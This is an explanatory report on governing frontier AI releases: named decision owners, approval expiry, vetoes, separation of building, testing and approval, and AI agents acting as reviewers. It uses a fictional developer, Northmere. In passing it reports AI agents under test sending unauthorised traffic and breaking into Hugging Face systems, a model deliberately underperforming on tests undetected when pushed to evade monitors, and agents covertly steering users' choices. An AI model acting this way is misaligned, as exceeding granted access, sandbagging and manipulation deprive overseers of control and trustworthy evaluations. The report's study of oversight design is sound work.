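The decision to class an incident as minor is the easiest to miss, because people often make it without noticing. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents under test. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, after the agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. A rule that somebody must sign before an incident counts as minor would have made someone consider whether the traffic was minor, though they might still have misjudged it.

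Someone also has to decide which releases are major. At Northmere only major releases go to the chief executive, so a manager who classifies a new agent tool as a small update has in effect chosen who approves it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers new models and significant changes in how the company deploys existing ones. The Safety Advisory Group, which only advises on most matters, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework applies.

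### Conditions, defaults and expiry

For each decision, Northmere then writes down the evidence the owner must have, what happens if that evidence is missing, and when the approval expires.

| Decision | Evidence required | If the evidence is missing | Approval lapses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Forecast of the model's abilities; security ready for that level | The run does not start | The run uses a fifth more computing than planned, or a mid-run test crosses a threshold |
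| Fix the test plan | Number of tasks and pass marks, written before any results | The full plan from the last major release applies | The model gains a tool or further training |
| Allow internal deployment | Alignment tests passed; monitoring switched on | The model stays in the sandbox | 60 days pass, or the model gets new permissions |
| Class an incident as minor | Logs, and the opinion of a second reader | The incident counts as serious | A similar incident occurs |
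| Make a major release | Results of every test in the plan; proof that safeguards work | Customers get only the features that finished tests cover | Six months pass, or the model or its uses change |
| Make a smaller release | Comparison with the version already approved | The release counts as major | The approval of the underlying model lapses |

The default in the third column matters most. Without one, missing evidence favours whoever wants to launch, because the launch date arrives whether or not the tests are finished. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a default of this kind. They commit to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that users may get around.

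OpenAI applied this kind of default to Astra in August 2026. Its early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company paused activities involving the model if they did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). About three weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. The caution was right in this case, but one case can't show how often the same default would delay a harmless model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as having reached a threshold when the company cannot rule that out, but only as an example of past practice, whereas a developer that wants to bind itself would write it as a rule.

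Expiry dates matter because the facts behind an approval change. Under the Code, a developer must report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If one of those conditions occurs, or the model is given tools or further training, the developer must update its report. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions.

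Agents need expiry dates even more than models do, because an agent keeps following a stored instruction after the person who wrote it has moved to another job. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it.

### One owner, and the people around the owner

With the conditions written, Northmere can put people against each decision.

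| Decision | Owner | Must be consulted | May stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Head of research | Heads of security and testing | Head of security |
| Fix the test plan | Head of testing | Heads of research and product | Nobody, but the chief executive may add tests |
| Allow internal deployment | Head of research | Heads of security and testing | Head of testing |
| Class an incident as minor | Head of security | The person who found it | Head of testing |
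| Make a major release | Chief executive | Heads of product, testing and security | Head of testing, and a board committee |
| Make a smaller release | Head of product | Head of testing | Head of testing |

Consulting someone means getting a written answer from them before deciding, but the owner doesn't have to agree with it. Those in the last column hold a veto. Northmere should grant vetoes sparingly, because someone who can block every decision soon comes under pressure not to use that power. Each owner also needs a named deputy, or whoever is in the office will end up making the decision when the owner is on holiday.

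The EU Code offers a ready-made division of much of this work. Its safety chapter, which appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, devotes Commitment 8 to who answers for "systemic" risks, the large-scale risks of the most capable models. It distinguishes four responsibilities:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages the risks.
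- **Ownership.** The executives who run research and product manage the risks that their own work creates, and pass parts of the job down to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive who does not run research or product, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners, checks them and assesses the risks.
- **Assurance.** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

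A developer that follows all four as written is presumed to have met this part of the Code. It may divide the work differently if it can justify the change, and smaller companies have lighter versions of the four.

Ownership goes to the head of product, even though that person wants the launch, because if a safety team owned the risk, product staff could treat it as somebody else's problem and the safety team would answer for choices it didn't make. Finance has settled on a similar arrangement. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, reported that effective firms leave non-financial risks, such as technology failures and misconduct, with the decision-makers closest to them and have expert staff challenge those people. That finding is professional opinion drawn from discussions with practitioners, and nobody has measured the effect. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework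 (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code and also has a section on responsibilities.

Commitment 8 does not require a single person to own each release decision, so three executives could each own part of Northmere's launch without anyone owning all of it. It also gives nobody a veto, though the Code's general rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks still applies.

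The Code also asks boards to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Outsiders can seldom check this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but the title doesn't show how many people work for its holder.

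### Who formally decides at five developers

At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision to deploy and accepts the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group only advises on launches. Leadership appoints its chair and members for a year at a time and can decide without the group, which the *Preparedness Framework* says cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision. In the more recent post on managing frontier AI risk, company staff make safety determinations that they "may" review with the advisory group, so consultation looks optional in at least some cases.

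In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the laws of California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation. Under the new framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, although the chief executive makes the decision to deploy. To fulfil that duty, the directors would need to know about a launch before it happens. In August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so anyone relying on its division of powers will need to check which version is in force.

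Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy or develop as a result. The Officer also approves relevant deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. If both must approve, either can stop a launch, which is a stronger control than OpenAI's. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them, and an officer who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to keep objecting. The Officer also has many roles, although staff can take complaints to someone else, and complaints about the Officer must go to at least one board member.

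The two cannot decide alone if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, must both approve the assessment. The extra approval is sensible because a company under pressure will find that argument persuasive.

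Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months, not with each release. A model much more capable than its predecessors gets its own analysis, but most smaller releases will fall between reports. In each report, Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions to make certain internal deployments since the previous one still appear reasonable. Few other developers promise anything similar.

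The other three developers have been vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, leaves approval to the appropriate corporate governance bodies and gives several internal councils as examples. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of the same year gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI, now part of SpaceX, wrote in its 2025 *Risk Management Framework* that it intended to designate risk owners for areas such as weapons and cyber-attack. This is useful, but the person responsible for cyber risk is not necessarily responsible for the launch decision. A reader of these three documents could not work out whom to ask about a particular release. Google may well have a clear answer internally, and a large company with many products has some reason to spread approvals over several councils,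 but it could still publish which council's chair signs the approval.

### Four things an answer needs

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a test for whether a company has assigned responsibility or only described doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any answer to include a named owner, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If a company has never used its stop, they would rather it say "we have not yet stopped anything" than describe a process.

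They care most about how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of stops is ambiguous, because a high count may mean that reviewers were alert or that earlier work was sloppy. If Northmere's 108 decisions in a year produced 30 written challenges and no changes, the board should ask whether the challenges were bad or the owners weren't listening.

OpenAI and Anthropic do reasonably well at naming an owner and a date for each decision. Both have held back work, OpenAI on Astra and Anthropic by delaying a training run. In both cases the people in charge chose to pause, so the pauses don't show that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could have stopped a chief executive who wanted to continue. Neither company's policy requires it to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge.

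The four tests are a proposal, and nobody has shown that companies which pass them release safer models. But Northmere can apply them to its own table in an afternoon. The table lists named owners and dates for the vetoes, but the head of testing has never stopped a release, so that veto is still untested and a rehearsal would help check whether it works.

### The person who signs for each batch of medicine

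European drug regulation has relied on named owners for decades. EU law requires a drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, normally a scientist with a relevant degree and practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, this person certifies in a register, which inspectors can read, that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the medicine's authorisation. The batch can't be sold without that certification, and authorities can suspend a Qualified Person once they open proceedings against them for neglecting their duties.

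The signature covers a narrow question that has a written standard, so a company can ask one person to answer it many times a year. Northmere's smaller releases could work this way. A major release is different because nobody has a specification for a safe frontier model.

A serious recent failure of the system came from a gap in that specification. In 2018 European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, because they contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. A Chinese supplier had introduced the impurity when it changed its manufacturing process in 2012. Qualified Persons had certified the tablets for years because the required tests did not cover NDMA. In 2020 the European Medicines Agency and national regulators recommended tighter guidance on impurities and clearer responsibilities for the companies involved. The certificates made it easy to find who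 had signed, but that could not make up for the missing test. Northmere therefore needs a separate owner for the test plan.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the personal signature adds. The United States gives the power to reject a batch to a company's quality control unit instead of a certified individual, and American regulators had to recall valsartan too.

### Named managers in British banks

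Britain's Senior Managers Regime is a closer model for release decisions, because it covers judgment calls by executives. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that top bankers had escaped responsibility for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, regulators have had to approve a bank's most senior managers individually. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together without gaps. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager only if they show that this person failed to take reasonable steps. An earlier version of this rule would have made managers prove their innocence, but Parliament dropped it before it took effect.

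In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor about a rule they have to follow. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, found that many banks struggled to explain what a breach of its conduct rules would look like in their own business. In 2025 the government and both regulators proposed to cut the regime's paperwork but, despite complaints about its cost, to keep the principle of individual accountability.

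The most useful case for an AI developer concerns a launch. In April 2018 TSB moved all of its roughly five million bank customers to a new computer platform, and many could not reach their accounts. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, held a named responsibility under the regime. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB had properly supervised the supplier running the platform. He had not checked well enough whether the supplier was ready. Regulators also fined the bank £48.65 million.

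Naming a responsible person evidently did not prevent a bad launch, but it let regulators ask specifically what that person had done to find out whether the supplier was ready. The same question applies to Northmere's chief executive, who will depend on test results that other people produce.

### Scapegoats, caution and committees

Critics of named ownership worry that companies will use the owner as a scapegoat. The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona is an example. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was streaming a video. Investigators also found that Uber had weak safety procedures and had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who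 takes the blame for a system they barely control.

The driver had responsibility but no authority over the things that made the car dangerous. Northmere can avoid repeating this by naming as owners only people who can delay the decision, demand more evidence and get the staff to produce it. The TSB case is reassuring because the bank's fine was almost 600 times the individual's. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to preserve who supplied the evidence and who objected, so that one person is not blamed for a failure of the whole company.

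Owners may also grow too cautious. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of individual heart surgeons' patients, surgeons and hospitals shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. An AI executive whose career depended on having no incidents would have a similar reason to refuse useful releases. Commercial pressure to release is currently strong, so excessive caution is a smaller concern at Northmere than in a hospital, but the concern could grow after a bad accident.

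The remedy is to judge owners on how they decided, not on how things turned out. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who expected to be judged on their decision process were less inclined to put more money into a failing choice than people who expected to answer for results. Setting a minimum target in advance also helped. The participants were students making imaginary investments, whose situation was very different from that of a chief executive with a launch date, but the result fits the surgeons' behaviour. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose much the same standard. They say reviewers should check whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, and should defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

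Committees bring wider knowledge to a decision and are less easily swayed by one person's enthusiasm, but they can leave no one feeling responsible for the result. At Northmere, the chief executive must consult a committee of department heads, and each member gives written advice under their own name. A company that prefers to let a committee decide can still name the chair as owner, as long as the chair can refuse approval.

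### Northmere's decision record

Rosenbacke and colleagues divide the decision record into five parts, which cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and how, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The chief executive completes all but the last part before the decision takes effect. Northmere's test result arrived on 4 May and the launch is due on 14 May.

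| Entry | Northmere's record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the new model to all customers on 14 May, for chat and as an agent |
| Owner and date | Helen Marsh, chief executive, 8 May |
| Evidence | From the head of testing: 6 failures in 400 permission tasks, against 2 in 400 for the previous model. All tests of the chat product complete. A test of 3,000 more realistic tasks began on 4 May and ends on 25 May |
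| Uncertainty | Chance could explain the gap. The model sometimes wrote that the tasks looked artificial, so its behaviour with customers may be better or worse |
| Objection from testing | Do not release the agent before the larger test ends |
| Reply | Accepted |
| Objection from product | Six in 400 is noise, a rival has launched, and customers have a date |
| Reply | Overridden for the agent. A gap that chance could explain does not show that the failure rate is acceptable |
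| Outcome | Chat goes on sale on 14 May with all tools switched off. The agent waits for the test, and 20 or more failures in 3,000 will mean no release |
| Can anyone stop or undo it? | The head of testing and the board committee can stop it until launch. Afterwards engineers can withdraw the model within an hour, as they did in a rehearsal on 2 April |
| Approval lapses | 14 November, or earlier if the model gains a tool or further training |
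| What happened | Owner to complete by 14 August |

Marsh could reasonably have put more weight on the rival's launch and released the agent to a few customers under close monitoring. The record would then have had to explain why that was safe enough. A record that read only "reviewed with the safety team, residual risk acceptable, approved" would be poor because it would give a later reviewer no specific claims to check and no named person to ask.

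The pass mark is the most important line because Marsh set it on 8 May, before anyone could know the result. If there are 23 failures in the test, the head of product can still argue for a release, but only by asking Marsh to depart from a pass mark she has already signed.

Northmere publishes a summary that names the owner and notes that staff challenged the decision. The full version names the objectors and stays inside the company, since Rosenbacke and colleagues want junior staff to be able to object without being penalized. Northmere keeps it for ten years. The EU Code sets the same period for a developer's documents on its models, tests and safeguards, but for key decisions the developer need only keep track of them and be able to show them to the AI Office on request.

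## Separating those who build, test, approve and check

Helen Marsh's decision record depends on numbers that other people gave her. She knows about the six failures because a researcher ran the test, counted every failure and told the head of testing, who passed the count on. The count could have been lower without anybody lying. A research team short of computing power can cut the number of tasks in the test, and a manager who wants to launch can keep asking for the failures to be reviewed until two of the six no longer seem to count.

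Companies separate duties so that no one person or team can build, test, approve and check the same release. The idea comes from handling money, where whoever approves a payment should not also record it. Barings, a London bank, let its Singapore trader Nick Leeson run the office that recorded and settled his own trades, which allowed him to hide his losses in an account meant for errors. The bank's internal auditors warned about this arrangement in 1994, but managers left it in place. The losses reached £827 million, and Barings collapsed in February 1995.

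### Which duties to keep apart

Even honest builders make poor final testers of their own model. They know roughly what the tests contain, they may have trained the model on similar tasks, and after months of work they tend to see a failure as a fluke. They should still test constantly while they build, because they'll find most faults that way. But the results that go to the decision owner should come from people who did not build the model, using tasks the builders have not seen. Safeguards also need independent testers, because a team that writes a misuse classifier will test it with attacks it has already thought of.

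Testers should not approve the launch, because they would then have to weigh revenue and customers' expectations, and could end up adjusting the test to fit those concerns. The person who approves the launch should not choose the tests either. At Northmere, the chief executive may add tests to the plan but cannot remove any.

Later, someone checks whether everyone else followed the rules. Northmere assigns this to internal audit, whose staff are independent of management and test for the board whether controls work.

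On paper, Northmere has already separated building, testing, approving and checking, but its reporting lines partly undo that separation. The head of testing reports to the head of research, who built the model, sets the testing budget and writes the head of testing's performance review.

### Reporting lines, budgets and keys

Northmere should move the head of testing out of research to report to the chief executive. Marsh is not neutral either, since she is responsible for the major releases and wants them to succeed. The company therefore also needs a rule requiring a board committee's consent before she can dismiss or replace the head of testing.

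The testing team's computing budget matters nearly as much, because tests run on the same chips as research. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team working on the long-term control of AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share. At Northmere, the larger permission test takes three weeks, partly because the testing team has to wait for chips. If the team had controlled enough computing power to finish in ten days, the result would have arrived on launch day, and Marsh could have used it to decide about the agent.

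Access rights can make the separation hard to ignore. A developer can build a lock into the servers that answer customers:

1. When training ends, a program calculates a fingerprint from the model's weights and safeguard settings, a short code that changes if anyone alters either.
2. The testing team tests the model with that fingerprint, and the head of testing signs the fingerprint with a digital key.
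3. The decision owner signs the same fingerprint with a different key.
4. The servers refuse to load any model that lacks both signatures.

Changing the lock should also take two people, but one person should be able to withdraw a model, because a mistaken withdrawal is much easier to fix than a mistaken launch.

OpenAI already uses similar controls for security. For models it rates High, it requires separated duties for access to its systems and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. Access to unreleased weights also needs approval from more than one person, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The final decision to launch needs approval from only one person, the chief executive or a delegate.

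### What a second signature is worth

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising approval in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, approval from any one reviewer is enough. Because reviewers make mistakes, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also fewer good ones. The better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how serious it is to accept a bad project or reject a good one.

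Suppose Northmere considers 100 candidates for release, ten of them unsafe, and a reviewer passes 90% of safe candidates and 20% of unsafe ones. One reviewer alone passes two unsafe candidates and blocks nine safe ones.

If two reviewers judge independently, and each approves 20% of unsafe candidates and 90% of safe ones, then requiring both to approve lets through 4% of unsafe candidates (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of safe ones (0.9 × 0.9). If one approval is enough, 36% of unsafe candidates pass, because both reviewers refuse only 64% of them.

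Suppose two reviewers must both approve a model, and each would pass 20% of unsafe candidates when judging independently. If the second reviewer instead copies the first half the time, then once the first has passed an unsafe candidate, the second passes it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. Overall, 12% of unsafe candidates get through, three times the 4% that would with independent reviewers.

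| Rule | Unsafe candidates released (of 10) | Safe candidates blocked (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 0.4 | 17.1 |
| Two independent reviewers, either may approve | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Both must approve, second copies first half the time | 1.2 | 13.1 |
| Three independent reviewers, any two must approve | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Requiring approval from a second independent reviewer stops 1.6 more unsafe candidates than using one reviewer, but it also blocks 8.1 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model is more than about five times as bad as blocking a safe one. It almost certainly is for a major release, especially since a blocked model is usually only delayed. It may not be for a new language in the chat product. The arrangement in the last row is attractive there, because it stops more unsafe candidates and blocks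 fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does, although it takes two more people's time.

Copying the first reviewer's judgment halves what the second reviewer adds. The company still pays both people, and its records show two signatures whether or not the second reviewer copied. So the reviewers' independence matters as much as the number of signatures, but it is much harder to see from outside the company.

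A second person's check may not be independent. Many hospitals, for example, require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a child. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses do this in an Australian children's hospital and reported in 2021 that only about 1% of the required double checks were independent. In most of the others, one nurse told the other what to expect, and those checks were no better at preventing errors than a single nurse's check.

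Northmere can keep its reviewers independent by having each write a verdict before seeing the other's and by giving them different evidence. It also has to stop teams from taking a refused release to another reviewer. Otherwise a hierarchy, where every reviewer must approve, becomes a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, even though no written rule has changed. A refusal should therefore be recorded against the model's fingerprint and stand until the reviewer withdraws it or the model changes.

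### When reviewers and builders make a deal

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers make honest mistakes. Jean Tirole, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), studied supervisors who might make deals with the people they supervise. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the worker, which they can hide but cannot forge. If the evidence would hurt the worker, the worker will offer the supervisor something to hide it, and a self-interested supervisor will accept if the offer is worth more than the reward for reporting. Tirole found that the owner does best to set the rewards so that no such deal is worth making. This costs money or weakens the worker's incentives, so supervision is worth less to the owner than it would be with an incorruptible supervisor.

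Managers who want a reviewer to hide a bad test result rarely offer cash. They may offer a good reference, a place on the next interesting project, or just continued friendship. Suppose a delay would cost Northmere's product managers $2 million in bonuses, and each favour is worth to the reviewer only a quarter of what it costs the managers. The managers could then offer the reviewer up to $500,000 worth of favours, so honest reporting has to be worth at least that much to the reviewer. Halving the bonuses that depend on the release date would halve that amount. It may be cheaper still to have the test system send raw results automatically to two people with different managers, so that the reviewer has no chance to hide anything.

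There is good experimental evidence that such arrangements change what inspectors report. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Duflo's team made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

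### The three lines model

Large companies usually organise this separation with the three lines model, which divides risk work between those who run the activity, those who advise and challenge them, and internal auditors who report to the board. The EU Code's division of responsibilities resembles it closely. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would sit where in an AI company:

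- **First line.** Research leads and product managers own the risks of what they build, up to the executives in charge of research and products. They test models, apply safeguards and report on the results.
- **Second line.** A risk management team and the legal and compliance team supply expertise that the first line lacks, then monitor and challenge its work. A chief risk officer answers for the process.
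- **Third line.** Internal auditors assess the other two.

Schuett finds it plausible that the three lines model would uncover some gaps, such as a risk that two teams each assume the other is handling. Schuett considers one of the best arguments for the model to be that internal auditors would spot risk management practices that do not work. It is hard to decide which line Northmere's head of testing belongs in. Schuett notes that technical safety teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and suggests that companies should generally avoid giving them second-line work. But Northmere's lawyers could not say whether six failures in 400 are noise, and a second line needs to be able to answer that question to challenge research. It makes more sense to put the testing team in the second line and write the duty to challenge into its job, which addresses most of Schuett's concern.

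Critics of the three lines of defence model can point to many failures, since banks were among its earliest users. Schuett summarises their main complaints. The first line earns money by taking risks, so it has reason to play them down. The second line is often too close to the first, knows less, and sees only what the first line chooses to show. The layers cost money and slow things down. Some critics also think the model gives a false sense of security because, as Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

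It is unclear whether the three lines of defence model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Scandals at firms that used it are weak evidence against it, though some of those firms may have applied it badly. Schuett suggests focusing less on whether the model works in general and more on how to set it up well. That is sensible, but it gives a company little basis for choosing between versions of the model.

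### Banks and drug factories

There is better evidence on one part of this separation, having an independent person with the standing to challenge risk-takers. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US banks, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

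A cautious bank might both lend carefully and hire a strong risk officer, so the officer may not have caused the difference. Tobias Berg (2015) got closer to cause and effect by studying mortgage applications at a large European bank. Applicants with good scores needed only a loan officer's approval, while those just below a cut-off also needed the risk department's. Applicants near the cut-off were nearly identical on either side, yet the extra approval cut default rates by more than half. This is the strongest evidence here for a second approver. However, a bank makes thousands of similar loans and learns within a few years which went bad, whereas Northmere makes eight major releases a year.

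American drug regulation makes this separation compulsory. Every manufacturer must have a quality control unit, which can reject ingredients, packaging and finished batches, and which reviews production records for errors. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the unit to be independent of production, but accepts that one person may do its job in a very small firm. Even with this legal mandate, for years one of FDA inspectors' most common complaints has been that a company has not written down the unit's procedures or does not follow them.

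In 2021 Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor in Baltimore, contaminated millions of doses of Covid vaccine. Investigators for the US House reported a year later that staff had removed the quality unit's "hold" tags from containers before an FDA visit. Anyone who can reach a container can remove its tag. A software lock that blocks a model's deployment without signed approval is harder to remove, provided that the people who want to launch the model do not administer the servers.

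### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI has one of the most detailed published chains of review. OpenAI (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the current version, staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers and put the results in a capabilities report. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. A second report lists how severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each possibility, evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stricter conditions, and leadership decides.

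The group sees evidence on capabilities and safeguards together, and it can ask outside experts for an opinion. OpenAI has also committed to documenting the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, so a chief executive who ignored the advice could not easily hide that from staff.

The main weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is that the executive who receives the advice also appoints the advisers and controls the budget for safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the advisory group's members as "internal safety leaders", so some of them may be judging safeguards that their own teams built. The framework sets no rule for that situation. The group also oversees how well the company follows the framework, so it checks a process in which it takes part. Only the board's safety committee is outside this chain.

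OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to the teams that build its models in July 2026. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, is leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, The Next Web reported. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three other departures among people who had led safety, ethics or alignment work at OpenAI.

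Chen has a point, because a tester who first sees a model ten days before launch has little influence over it. But OpenAI has also refused a release since the reorganisation. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on reporting its work to them. The quotation is from Saachi Jain, who now leads safety systems. Jain described a trade-off, since the model was also better than its predecessors at persisting with hard tasks. The decision supports integration, although OpenAI was under heavy public criticism that month and had other reasons to be careful. The structure will matter most when leadership badly wants a launch and the safety staff do not.

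OpenAI could keep the early involvement and fix much of the weakness by letting the board appoint the group's members and barring them from voting on their own teams' safeguards.

### A test in India

A release can also bypass the reviewers. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, before GPT-4 was public. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

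Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. It said that the tests were small and that approval came later.

OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of this by accident. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in *The Optimist* (2025) that an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned the missed approval. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. OpenAI later published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. The summary did not mention the Indian tests.

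Microsoft has acknowledged that a joint approval rule existed and that its staff served the model without the approval. The public accounts don't show that anyone in India came to harm, or whether the safety board would have refused if asked. The staff could bypass the rule because Microsoft had the model on its own servers, so a developer that gives weights to a partner should require the same two-signature lock on the partner's machines.

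### When AI agents do the reviewing

All of this assumes that different people do the different jobs. At the leading developers, AI agents now do much of the building and a growing share of the reviewing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase. Agents lead 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that they do most of a task from a general request while people supervise. Companies still say that people make the consequential launch decisions.

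People directly review very little of the agents' activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Most of this work is harmless, and no company could have people read all of it. But the monitors are also AI systems, and may share blind spots with the agents they watch. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

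In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, an AI reviewer that shares most of the builder's blind spots is a second reviewer who usually copies the first. Suppose each reviewer, judging alone, would approve two of ten unsafe candidates. If the second copied the first nine times in ten, requiring both approvals would still let through 1.84 on average. An agent could also hide its own weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitors. Because the researchers had told it to do so, this is evidence of what a model could do, not of what Astra does in ordinary use.

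Having a person give final approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. A chief executive who approves a release after reading one agent's summary of another agent's tests may add very little scrutiny.

Northmere can keep its duties separate with a few more rules. An agent counts as a member of any team that can instruct it, so the research team's agents cannot run the official tests or open the files that hold the test tasks. For major releases, at least one reviewer is a person who works from raw logs rather than summaries. Only people hold the signing keys. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want every company to publish a list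 of the decisions that require human approval, and the six in Northmere's table would be a reasonable start.

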